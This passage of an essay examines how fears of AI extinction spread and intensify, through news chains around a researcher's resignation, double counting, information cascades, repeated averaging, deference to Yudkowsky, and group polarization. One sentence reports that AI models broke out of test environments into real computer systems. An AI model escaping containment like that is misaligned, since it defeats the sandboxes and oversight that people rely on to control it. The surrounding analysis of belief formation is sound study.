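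The study also had no group that rated the risk twice without reading anything in between, so some of the 13-point rise may have come from just thinking about the subject. The articles made as many good points as bad ones, but the bad points may have been more important, so a growing share of negative statements is not always an error.

The participants were also young strangers writing to someone they could not talk to. In these communities, a newcomer can ask a housemate what they meant, and a LessWrong user who misreports a well-known essay can expect to be corrected in the comments. But a friend's worry may carry more weight than a stranger's, so the experiment could understate amplification as easily as overstate it.

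AI extinction closely fits the definition of a dread risk because most people have no control over it and did not agree to it, and it would kill everyone. If dread does strengthen amplification, people should be especially likely to amplify warnings about AI.

But the people passing on these warnings often know the subject well. In the experiment, even the most knowledgeable third rated their knowledge between 39 and 71 out of 100, and a score of 40 to 60 meant having read more than five articles or one book. Many regular LessWrong users have read much more than that about AI. Jagiello and Hills' statistical model of all the chains gives a rough idea of how much this might matter:

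negativity passed on = 0.381 + 0.565 × negativity received + 0.188 × initial perceived risk − 0.362 × prior knowledge

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. If everyone in a chain rates the initial risk at 0.5 and their knowledge at 0.3, the formula predicts that a first person who receives a half-negative message will pass on one that is 65% negative. The next person's message will be 73% negative, and later ones will level off at about 84%. If everyone's knowledge is 0.7, the messages stay close to 51% negative. If their knowledge is 0.7 but their initial perceived risk is 0.9, the messages level off at about 68%.

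That last chain is probably the best match for an AI safety office. Knowledge keeps the messages more balanced than they would be among beginners, but the members' existing worry makes them less balanced. These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on treating correlations as causes and very few participants rated their knowledge as high as 0.7. In the nuclear chains alone, the effect of knowledge on what people wrote was smaller and not statistically significant. Newcomers almost always start at the low end of the knowledge scale.

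LessWrong readers can also usually click through to the original text, whereas most participants in the experiment saw only the latest message. The experiment suggests that this access would reduce factual errors more than gloom. But the original is often an argument for doom, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rather than a balanced set of articles. If a friend reports Yudkowsky's 99.5% as "pretty likely", the friend has understated it, and a newcomer who then reads the book may become more worried.

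Reassurances sometimes spread better than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, connected players who did not know whether a simulated disaster would strike could signal to each other that they were safe or in danger. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that when a disaster was coming, false safe signals reached more people in the first round, but true warnings reached more in later rounds. Players could thus get better at spreading warnings with practice. People cannot practise responding to human extinction, so it is hard to know whether newcomers to AI risk would behave more like first-round players or experienced ones.

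How a message presents AI can change how risky people think it is. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* reports an experiment on using generative AI for health advice. Participants perceived more risk after coverage that emphasized the risks than after coverage that emphasized the benefits. This difference accounted for about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk not explained by the experiment's other factors, which is a large effect. However, bad medical advice is a much more familiar danger than extinction, and the participants were responding to media coverage rather than to friends.

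### How online communities differ

Some online communities seem to amplify risks more than others. In October 2024, X (formerly Twitter) announced terms of service that allowed it to train AI on users' posts. In *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics*, Liu (2026) compared how creators such as artists, scholars, software developers and news accounts reacted. Overall, posts about privacy risks drew nearly four times as many responses as other posts. The ratio was about 20 for creators and 30 for news accounts. Scholars and developers also gave the risk a fair amount of attention, but their posts about it drew little extra response.

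Liu attributes the difference partly to professional norms, since scholars and developers tend to favour detached analysis. Members of AI safety circles have similar norms, but like the artists they also have a personal stake in their subject, and many of them work on it for a living. Liu's results cannot show whether the norms or the personal stake would matter more. The study covered only 24 accounts and lists just five scholars and two developers among them, and a reply to a post does not show whether the writer has become more afraid.

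In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about compulsive chatbot use, and used language models to sort them by theme. Fear was highest in posts about losing control to AI and about technical risks. One user who had followed expert discussion of AI risk described being "genuinely terrified" and panicking about dying young.

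Zhu and colleagues argue that concerns grow stronger as forum users repeat them and point each other to what others say. About a fifth of the posts they classified fall under "Social Influence and Risk Amplification", but these posts are on subjects such as job losses, deepfakes and the running of the forums, so the category's size is weak evidence of how much users influence each other. People who post on a forum about AI dangers were also probably worried before they joined.

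### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A recent warning about AI follows the framework almost step by step. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Newsday.

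Kasperson and colleagues included resignations on grounds of conscience in their 1988 list of events with high signal value. They suggested that people take such a resignation to mean that managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. But in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. Coxon worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. A reader who took his resignation as proof of a cover-up would have gone further than he did.

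Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies had been toning down their warnings in public, and a newcomer who goes to parties with AI researchers would hear a more frightening account than a newspaper reader does. That account might also be more honest.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that two colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes from this exchange, said Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. The story then passed from X to Axios and on to the website Raw Story, which ran it as *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom*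 (2026).

| Source | Claim | Time frame | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | People building AI believe it could kill everyone | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI could kill all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Marks | AI developers believe it could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly the next few years | None |
| VandeHei and Allen, opening sentence | AI could destroy humans | This decade | None |
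| Raw Story, headline and summary | AI could kill everyone on Earth | Before the decade is over | None |

VandeHei and Allen quoted all three researchers further down, but their opening sentence attributed Coxon's deadline to the whole group, even though Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Raw Story's headline and summary omitted Hubinger's probability, the only number anyone had offered. By then, Coxon's statement about what AI developers believe had also become a direct warning about what AI could do. As with triclosan, the details changed as people passed the warning on, but the sense of danger remained.

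Small hedges were also easy to lose. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted him accurately but then paraphrased him as saying that the company was not on a path to finding one, which is more pessimistic. Stanciuc also corrected an exaggeration, pointing out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake.

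The coverage also included a vivid image and a public dispute, both of which Kasperson and colleagues expected to amplify a warning. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* featured Coxon's remark that AI development did not look very different from *The Terminator*. Critics argued that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon told Mills that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI.

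Politicians responded within days. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff.

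Coxon's posts were not the only cause of this. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings days before Coxon resigned. Senator Ted Cruz responded to the news by pointing to a bill he was writing with two colleagues, but one of them, John Thune, had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Politicians may have been reacting to a real increase in danger as well as to a dramatic resignation.

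Some politicians played down the warnings. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reported that President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. A week after the resignation, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence in Washington. The warnings still reached New York, where the City Council was considering its own AI safety bills. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Coxon was due to testify there on 5 October, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies.

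## How one pessimist's estimate is counted many times

Someone who saw the news of Jacob Coxon's resignation on X and on a news site, and then heard it from two friends, received one warning four times. If they treat it as four warnings, they will end up more worried than the evidence justifies, even if nobody exaggerated. A newcomer can make the same mistake with p(doom). A few prominent pessimists have published very high estimates, and many of the people a newcomer meets have moved their own estimates towards those, so their estimates are not fully independent.

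Priya, the invented newcomer, had reached 7.5%, or odds of 4 to 49, by reading the arguments. Suppose she then makes five friends who are all very worried about AI. All five took their view from the same writer and have added nothing to it. If the writer's opinion deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, Priya should double her odds once, to 8 to 49, or about 14%. If she treats her friends as five people who each looked into the question separately, she counts the writer's opinion five times and doubles her odds each time, to 128 to 49, or about 72%.

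Real friends usually add a little evidence of their own. If each friend's own thinking deserved a ratio of 1.1 on top of the writer's 2, Priya's estimate should be about 21%. To work that out, she would have to know what each friend had read and checked, and people seldom ask that.

### Double counting in the laboratory

Economists call Priya's mistake double counting or correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people make it even when they can see exactly how their sources overlap. Participants estimated an unknown number, and four computers each produced an independent guess at it. Some participants saw the four guesses. Others saw the first computer's guess and three reports, each averaging that guess with a different one of the other three. Enke and Zimmermann explained the averaging to them, so anyone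 could recover the original guesses with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the guesses are 20, 4, 8 and 8, which average 10. The second group sees 20, 12, 14 and 14, and anyone who just averages those gets 15. The first computer's guess then carries 62.5% of the weight when it should carry 25%.

Many participants did roughly that, while others corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. Most could do the arithmetic, and they did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the original guesses or simplified the problem, so the difficulty seems to lie in noticing the overlap. A newcomer to AI safety has a harder task, because they have no diagram showing who read whom.

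Judging each source correctly is not enough to avoid the problem. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, analyses a media owner who controls several outlets. Readers know how informative each outlet is, but don't realise that what one publishes may depend on what another publishes. The owner can still sway them by coordinating the outlets' content. Nobody coordinates Priya's friends, but she could also judge a book, a podcast and a housemate correctly one at a time and then combine them wrongly.

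### Information cascades

Priya's friends told her what they thought, but often we see only what other people do and have to guess their reasons. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead rational people to stop adding information of their own. The paper called the result an informational cascade, though most people now say "information cascade".

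In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each person gets a private hint that is right with probability p > ½, and sees the choices of everyone before them but not their hints.

The first person follows their own hint. The second infers that hint from the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if their own hint disagrees with it. If both adopt, the third person should adopt too, even with a discouraging hint, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so they learn nothing from the third choice. They and everyone after them are in the same position as the third person, so a thousand people may adopt based on only two hints.

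After an even number of people n, the probability that no cascade has begun is (p − p²)^(n/2). Even if the hints are barely better than a coin toss, this is below 0.1% after ten people. The probability that the group eventually settles on the wrong choice is

(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With hints that are right 70% of the time, this comes to about 25%. If a hundred people pooled such hints, the majority would almost certainly be right.

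Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the first rejection is a reason to reject it again, and a third referee who learns of both rejections has even more reason to. A good paper could become unpublishable even though every referee behaved sensibly.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information that a small piece of public news can be enough to reverse everyone's behaviour. Conformity that a group enforces by punishing dissenters is not fragile in this way. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), notes that learning from others can also combine what people know very efficiently.

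Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Participants took turns privately drawing a ball from an urn, then announced which of two colour mixtures they thought the urn held. Cascades formed in more than 70% of the rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong mixture.

Later experiments suggest that people cascade less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker's reanalysis of 13 of them, found that people typically went against their own hint only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about two to one. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), by Jacob Goeree and colleagues, used much longer queues of people and found that cascades kept breaking, often improving accuracy.

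P(doom) fits the model only loosely, because a percentage reveals far more than a yes or no, and each person can adjust theirs to reflect what they know. Visible yes-or-no decisions, such as leaving a good job for AI safety or moving to Berkeley, fit better. A newcomer who meets twenty clever people who have done this sees twenty choices, but the last fifteen people may have been following the first five. A machine learning researcher who ignores the risk because everyone else in the department does may also be in a cascade.

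### Repeated averaging

People who live or work together compare opinions many times, not once in a queue. Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the whole group's latest estimates:

x_i(t+1) = Σ w_ij x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is person j's estimate in round t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1 and include some weight on their own estimate.

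Suppose everyone in Priya's group starts at 7.5% except one pessimist, who never moves from 95%. In every round, the others give the pessimist 10% of the weight and share the remaining 90% among themselves. They reach 16% after one round, 43% after five and about 64% after ten, and they eventually approach 95%.

The others could reasonably give the pessimist 10% of the weight once, but they do it again in every round, although the pessimist has said nothing new and their own estimates already include the pessimist's view. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, a person's influence on the group depends partly on accuracy and partly on how well connected they are. A writer whom everybody reads will therefore have more influence than an equally accurate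 researcher whom few people know.

In the same model, opinions on separate questions tend to line up along a single dimension, which would make it harder to gather independent evidence about AI. In a group with persuasion bias, the same people might give the gloomy answer to three different questions: how soon powerful AI will arrive, how suddenly it will improve and how hard it will be to control.

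Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed a variant in which people never entirely abandon their first judgement, which they set out in *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990):

x_i(t+1) = λ Σ w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ) x_i(0)

If λ is 0.9, each member of Priya's group works out the same average as before, but gives it 90% of the weight and gives their original estimate of 7.5% the other 10%. They settle near 49% instead of 95%. If they give their original estimate 30% of the weight, they settle at about 24%.

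Adding a stubborn sceptic has a similar effect. Suppose the members give no extra weight to their first judgements, but a sceptic who never moves from 1% also gets 10% of the weight in each round. The group then settles at 48%. In a model like this, the final estimate depends heavily on which stubborn people are in the group and very little on what anyone knew at the start.

These weights are invented, and real people may stop listening to a pessimist who repeats himself. But many people seem to average in roughly this way. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri gave members of seven-person networks private hints about which of two bags they had, then let them guess repeatedly while watching their neighbours' guesses. They estimated that about 10% of participants from Indian villages reasoned as Bayes' rule requires,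 compared with about half of the students at a university in Mexico City. The rest behaved more like DeGroot's averagers. Rationalists, who study Bayes' rule, might do better than the students, but nobody has tested them.

Influence can also make a group more accurate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola asked people to estimate quantities and revise their answers after seeing other people's. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When one person sat at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, which helped only if that answer lay in the direction of the truth. By this account, an admired writer at the centre of a community makes the group less accurate only if the writer is wrong, and in the case of AI, people disagree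 about whether the writer is wrong.

### Familiar claims

Repeating a claim can make people believe it more, even if they aren't trying to combine sources. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first reported it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, students rated how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The ratings of the other statements did not rise.

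The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people already knew, such as the claim that the pleated skirt Scotsmen wear is called a sari. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber repeated statements up to 27 times for *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2021) and found diminishing returns, with the largest increase in perceived truth at the second encounter.

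Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues studied a situation closer to Priya's in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007). They found that people who heard one member of a group express an opinion several times thought the opinion was more common in the group, even when they knew the same person had been speaking each time. If newcomers respond the same way, one talkative pessimist in a house could make them think most of the house agrees.

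It is less clear that repetition would raise an estimate of a contested probability. Most of these experiments used trivia that participants had little reason to think about, whereas a newcomer may spend weeks thinking about whether AI will kill everyone. Repeatedly hearing "AI could kill everyone" may make the possibility feel more real without making 60% seem a better estimate than 6%. Newcomers also hear reassuring claims repeatedly, at least outside the community, and repetition should make those more believable too.

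*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier et al., 2020) reported that people who judged a false statement's accuracy when they first saw it did not later believe it when it was repeated, provided they knew enough to reject it. Rationalists make a habit of asking whether things are true. But a newcomer rarely knows enough to reject a claim about how advanced AI will behave, so the habit may help them less than it helps someone judging familiar facts.

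### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, framed as an announcement of a new strategy for MIRI. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would earn one unit of dignity. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, and not to pretend that things were better than they were. He was serious about the probability, though some readers took the date to mean he was joking.

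The post gave readers who already knew Yudkowsky's views little new evidence about AI, but it still provoked a big reaction. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel worried partly about "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who have deferred to Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and developed many of the early arguments. Among the old predictions that he considers overconfident are these:

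- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement who would need some deep insights but little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

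Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk had important gaps and did not justify the roughly 50% probability that Yudkowsky remembers holding at the time. He concluded that newcomers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

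A poor track record is a reason to give Yudkowsky's opinion a lower likelihood ratio, while a cascade makes people apply that ratio too many times. In Priya's case, the repeated counting is a much bigger problem than the ratio itself. She ends up at 38% if she lowers the writer's ratio from 2 to 1.5 but still counts it five times, compared with 14% if she leaves it at 2 and counts it once.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look better only because they predict less. He agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but thought people should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously and allow for overconfidence in his numbers.

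Ngo also saw a danger in Garfinkel's alternative. Some people state what they think after looking at the arguments themselves, and others state an estimate they have already adjusted towards everyone else's. Adjusted estimates usually look more moderate and better calibrated. Ngo argued that if newcomers prefer to defer to people who adjust their estimates, they will be deferring to people who defer to others, and original thinkers will lose their influence. The group is still averaging repeatedly, as in DeGroot's model, and its reasons for settling on a moderate figure are equally poor.

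Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter a lot to anyone making decisions now. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent a deadly pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. So a funder who accidentally counts one pessimist's estimate five times could abandon projects worth supporting.

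Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's estimate was nearer 95%, and that 99.99% applied only if no "miracles" occurred, meaning only if his views did not turn out to be too pessimistic. The odds of doom are more than 500 times higher at 99.99% than at 95%. Even people who had followed Yudkowsky for years could not agree on which number to defer to.

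Commenters also disagreed about how to count Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author. One said that Soares had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached nearly the same estimate, which seemed to count as separate evidence. Another replied that he was weak independent evidence, because he was MIRI's executive director and could hardly have got the job if he had disagreed. The first commenter answered that Soares had years of research behind him and his own detailed picture of the problem. Soares's agreement is some evidence if he could have ended up disagreeing, but it is weaker evidence if MIRI would then have chosen another director who agreed, and people would now be citing that director instead.

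A commenter who was new to effective altruism wondered why so few people challenged the very confident predictions of doom within ten years, and put it down to reverence for Yudkowsky. A newcomer who simply deferred would have had less reason to comment, so this one's suspicion of the deference is weak evidence of how newcomers usually react.

Garfinkel later posted a long list of second thoughts. He admitted that he had not properly defended his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and said he would either drop it or argue for it at length. He also said he would explain how he had chosen his examples, and might remove one about a technical argument. But he still thought that deference to Yudkowsky had a large effect on people's views. His main evidence was "Death with Dignity", which had no substantial new arguments. He could not imagine a similar post by somebody else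 having nearly as much impact.

One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had written hundreds of thousands of words about the difficulty of the problem in the months before the post, so readers were not relying on his authority alone. Another doubted that many people had read those discussions, because they were very long and had no summaries. The same commenter suggested that people might read the arguments on both sides and then defer to Yudkowsky about how strong they were, which would be hard to detect, even for the people doing it.

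Replies to a post can also look like further support for it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed, and objects only that "dying with dignity" is a demotivating way to think about it. A newcomer who read the original post and this reply might count two people who expect doom, even though the reply gives no new reason to expect it.

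Some of Yudkowsky's admirers also think the community deferred to him too much. *The problem of graceful deference* calls him the best strategic thinker on AI risk, but suggests that people who followed him put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build dangerous AI. It describes this as "a distributed correlated failure, caused by deference". If everyone copies one person's priorities, they also copy that person's mistakes, and few people work on alternatives.

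### Shorter timelines in 2017

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, called timelines in the field, may have spread through the same circles in a similar way. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that someone at a conference in early 2017 remarked on a "short timelines bug" going around, as if it were an illness. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. MIRI's and CFAR's leaders came to similar views.

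One person told Taylor that his timelines only ever seemed to get shorter, so he had decided to make the whole change at once. This can be good reasoning, because if you can predict that future evidence will shorten your timelines, you should shorten them now. But if his timelines had been getting shorter because he kept hearing the same researcher's opinion from different people, he would have been counting repetitions of that opinion he hadn't even heard yet.

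Taylor doubted that human-level AI would come so soon, and says people tried hard to change her mind. One told her that to disagree, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at meta-rationality, roughly the skill of judging how far to trust your own and other people's reasoning. Taylor later added to her post that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. A newcomer who accepted it could disagree with him only by claiming to be cleverer than he is, so their agreement would give other people no evidence that he is right.

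She also describes growing secrecy. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and someone discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive, saying that open discussion among rationalists might bring it closer. Cascades form because people can see what others have concluded without seeing their evidence, and a rule against discussing evidence puts everyone in that position. The secrecy may still have been a sensible precaution if the danger was real.

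Taylor wrote this years later about a period that ended in a psychotic breakdown, and other people who were there may remember it differently. People also had a good reason to expect faster progress, because AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A forecast of 5 to 15 years made in early 2017 covers 2022 to 2032, and after the progress of the past few years it looks far better than the longer forecasts that were common at the time. It may turn out to be right even if people picked it up from each other.

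### Reasonable deference

Garfinkel accepts some deference. He says that if he had ten hours to form an opinion about an application of nanotechnology, he would neither spend them learning the chemistry from scratch nor ignore people who had already studied the question. Following others also makes people more accurate in the cascade model. With hints that are right 70% of the time, someone who joins a cascade is right about 75% of the time, though their choice doesn't help anyone who comes later.

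Many experts also became worried without taking their estimate from Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, began warning about AI in 2023, after decades of building it. He has said that he personally thinks the risk is above 50%, but that he gives 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of less worried colleagues, so deference lowered his estimate. A newcomer can reasonably count him separately from Yudkowsky, though not as completely independent, since experts read each other and discuss many of the same arguments.

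Hinton's two figures illustrate a distinction that rationalists and effective altruists encourage people to make. An "inside view" or "independent impression" is what you think after weighing the arguments yourself, while an "all-things-considered" view also takes account of what other people think. Writers on LessWrong often begin a post by saying how confident they are and how they reached their conclusion. In *The problem of graceful deference*, for example, the writer wishes they had explained their choice of research mainly by saying that Yudkowsky was working on the same thing, that it seemed interesting and that they knew maths. From that answer, a newcomer would know not to count the writer's view as another independent one. Few communities ask people to be this open about whom they are copying, and this openness should reduce double counting where people practise it.

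Priya could ask each of her five friends what they would think if they had never read the writer, and which parts of the argument they had checked. If Priya is like Enke and Zimmermann's participants, just thinking about the original sources would remove much of her error. But people forget where they got their beliefs, and a friend who absorbed a view over two years of dinners may think they worked it out alone.

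A group can avoid this by having everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. Each student answered each question five times, and some saw other people's answers in between. Those students became more confident and their answers became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. They had disagreed more in their first answers, before they saw anyone else's.

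People's first estimates are not fully independent if they have read the same things. If everyone in an introductory AI safety course reads the same three essays, their private estimates may agree closely before they discuss the subject. But it is possible to discount people too heavily for sharing a source. If Priya ignored her friends completely because they had all read one writer, she would lose whatever they learned by testing the argument. What they learned is worth less if most of the people who tested the argument and were not convinced have left the community, because Priya will then hear mostly from readers who agreed.

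## How discussion among like-minded people shifts estimates

Discussion changes a group's average estimate, which would not happen if all the members gave everyone else's estimate equal weight. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a pattern found in many experiments. After talking, a group tends to hold a more extreme version of the view its members leaned towards beforehand. Psychologists call this group polarization, though the members usually move in the same direction and end up closer together rather than splitting into two camps.

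Newcomers could therefore become more worried about AI by talking to people no more worried than themselves, even without a famous pessimist involved.

### Experiments on group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked management students to advise people in twelve imaginary dilemmas. In one, an engineer with a secure job could move to a new company that might fail. For each dilemma, the students wrote down the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option. They then discussed the dilemmas in groups until they agreed on an answer to each. Twelve of the 13 groups tended to choose more risk than their members had chosen alone.

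Psychologists called this the "risky shift" until they noticed that groups became more cautious after discussing some dilemmas, such as one about a couple who were thinking of marrying although they had been quarrelling. On these dilemmas, people had already leaned towards caution before they talked.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969) that the effect was not specific to risk. Secondary-school students in Paris rated their agreement with statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, first alone, then in groups of four that had to agree on an answer, then alone again. On a scale from −3 to +3, their mildly favourable view of de Gaulle rose from about 0.9 alone to about 1.2 in groups, and their mildly unfavourable view of Americans fell from about −0.6 to about −1.0.

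*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the experiment closest to life in a like-minded community. It brought together 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. People from each city met in small groups with others from the same city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. On a ten-point scale, support for the United States signing a treaty on global warming fell from about 5.1 to about 3.0 among people from Colorado Springs. Among those from Boulder it rose from about 9.2 to 9.4, with little room to go higher.

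Participants' anonymous opinions also shifted between the start and end of the experiment, so they were not merely conforming in public. But they discussed political questions on which most adults have already taken a side, and they met only once. None of these experiments measured how likely participants thought a disaster was.

### New arguments and social comparison

One of psychologists' two main explanations for polarization is persuasive-arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s. Each member of a group knows some of the arguments on a question, and members who lean the same way mostly know arguments for the same side. When they talk, each hears new arguments, most of which favour the side they already leaned toward.

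Suppose Priya talks to two friends about whether the risk from AI is high. Each of the three knows two arguments that it is, and no two of them know the same ones. All three know the same single argument that it isn't. If each person simply subtracts the arguments against from the arguments for, then

before the discussion: 2 − 1 = +1

after the discussion: 6 − 1 = +5

Nobody began above +1, yet all three finish at +5, which repeated averaging could never produce.

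If each argument for high risk multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the argument against divides them by 1.5, someone who starts at 2% reaches 3% from the arguments they already knew and 13% after the conversation. Each friend heard four new arguments, counted each of them once and adjusted their estimate accordingly, so none of them made the kind of mistake Priya made when she counted one writer's opinion five times.

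The group can still be badly wrong. Suppose there are twelve equally good arguments, six for high risk and six against, and the friends know all of the first six but only one of the others. Someone who knew all twelve would stay at 2%. The friends can't discover this by thinking harder about the seven arguments they have, but they could ask where those arguments came from. If the six for high risk all came from a reading list compiled by worried people, the lack of counterarguments on the list is poor evidence that there aren't any.

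The same theory also allows discussion to lower estimates of risk. Suppose instead that all three friends know the same two arguments for high risk, and each knows a different argument against it. Each again begins at +1, but after they share their arguments, all three finish at 2 − 3 = −1. A group that leans towards doom can become less worried if its members' arguments against high risk vary more from person to person than their arguments for it.

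Actual conversations don't pool knowledge this neatly. Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and often fail to mention what only one member knows. In the first example, that would help the lone counterargument, since all three friends could bring it up.

The other explanation, social comparison, is that estimates can shift without anyone hearing a new argument. People like to think they hold the right view at least as firmly as their peers do. Someone who says 20% may think they take AI risk unusually seriously, until they learn that the rest of the group says 30%. They may then move up to 30% just to keep seeing themselves as someone who takes the risk seriously. In some experiments, people shifted after learning only what others thought. Agreement can also make people more confident. Robert Baron and colleagues reported in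 1996 that people who learned that others shared their opinion became surer of it and more extreme.

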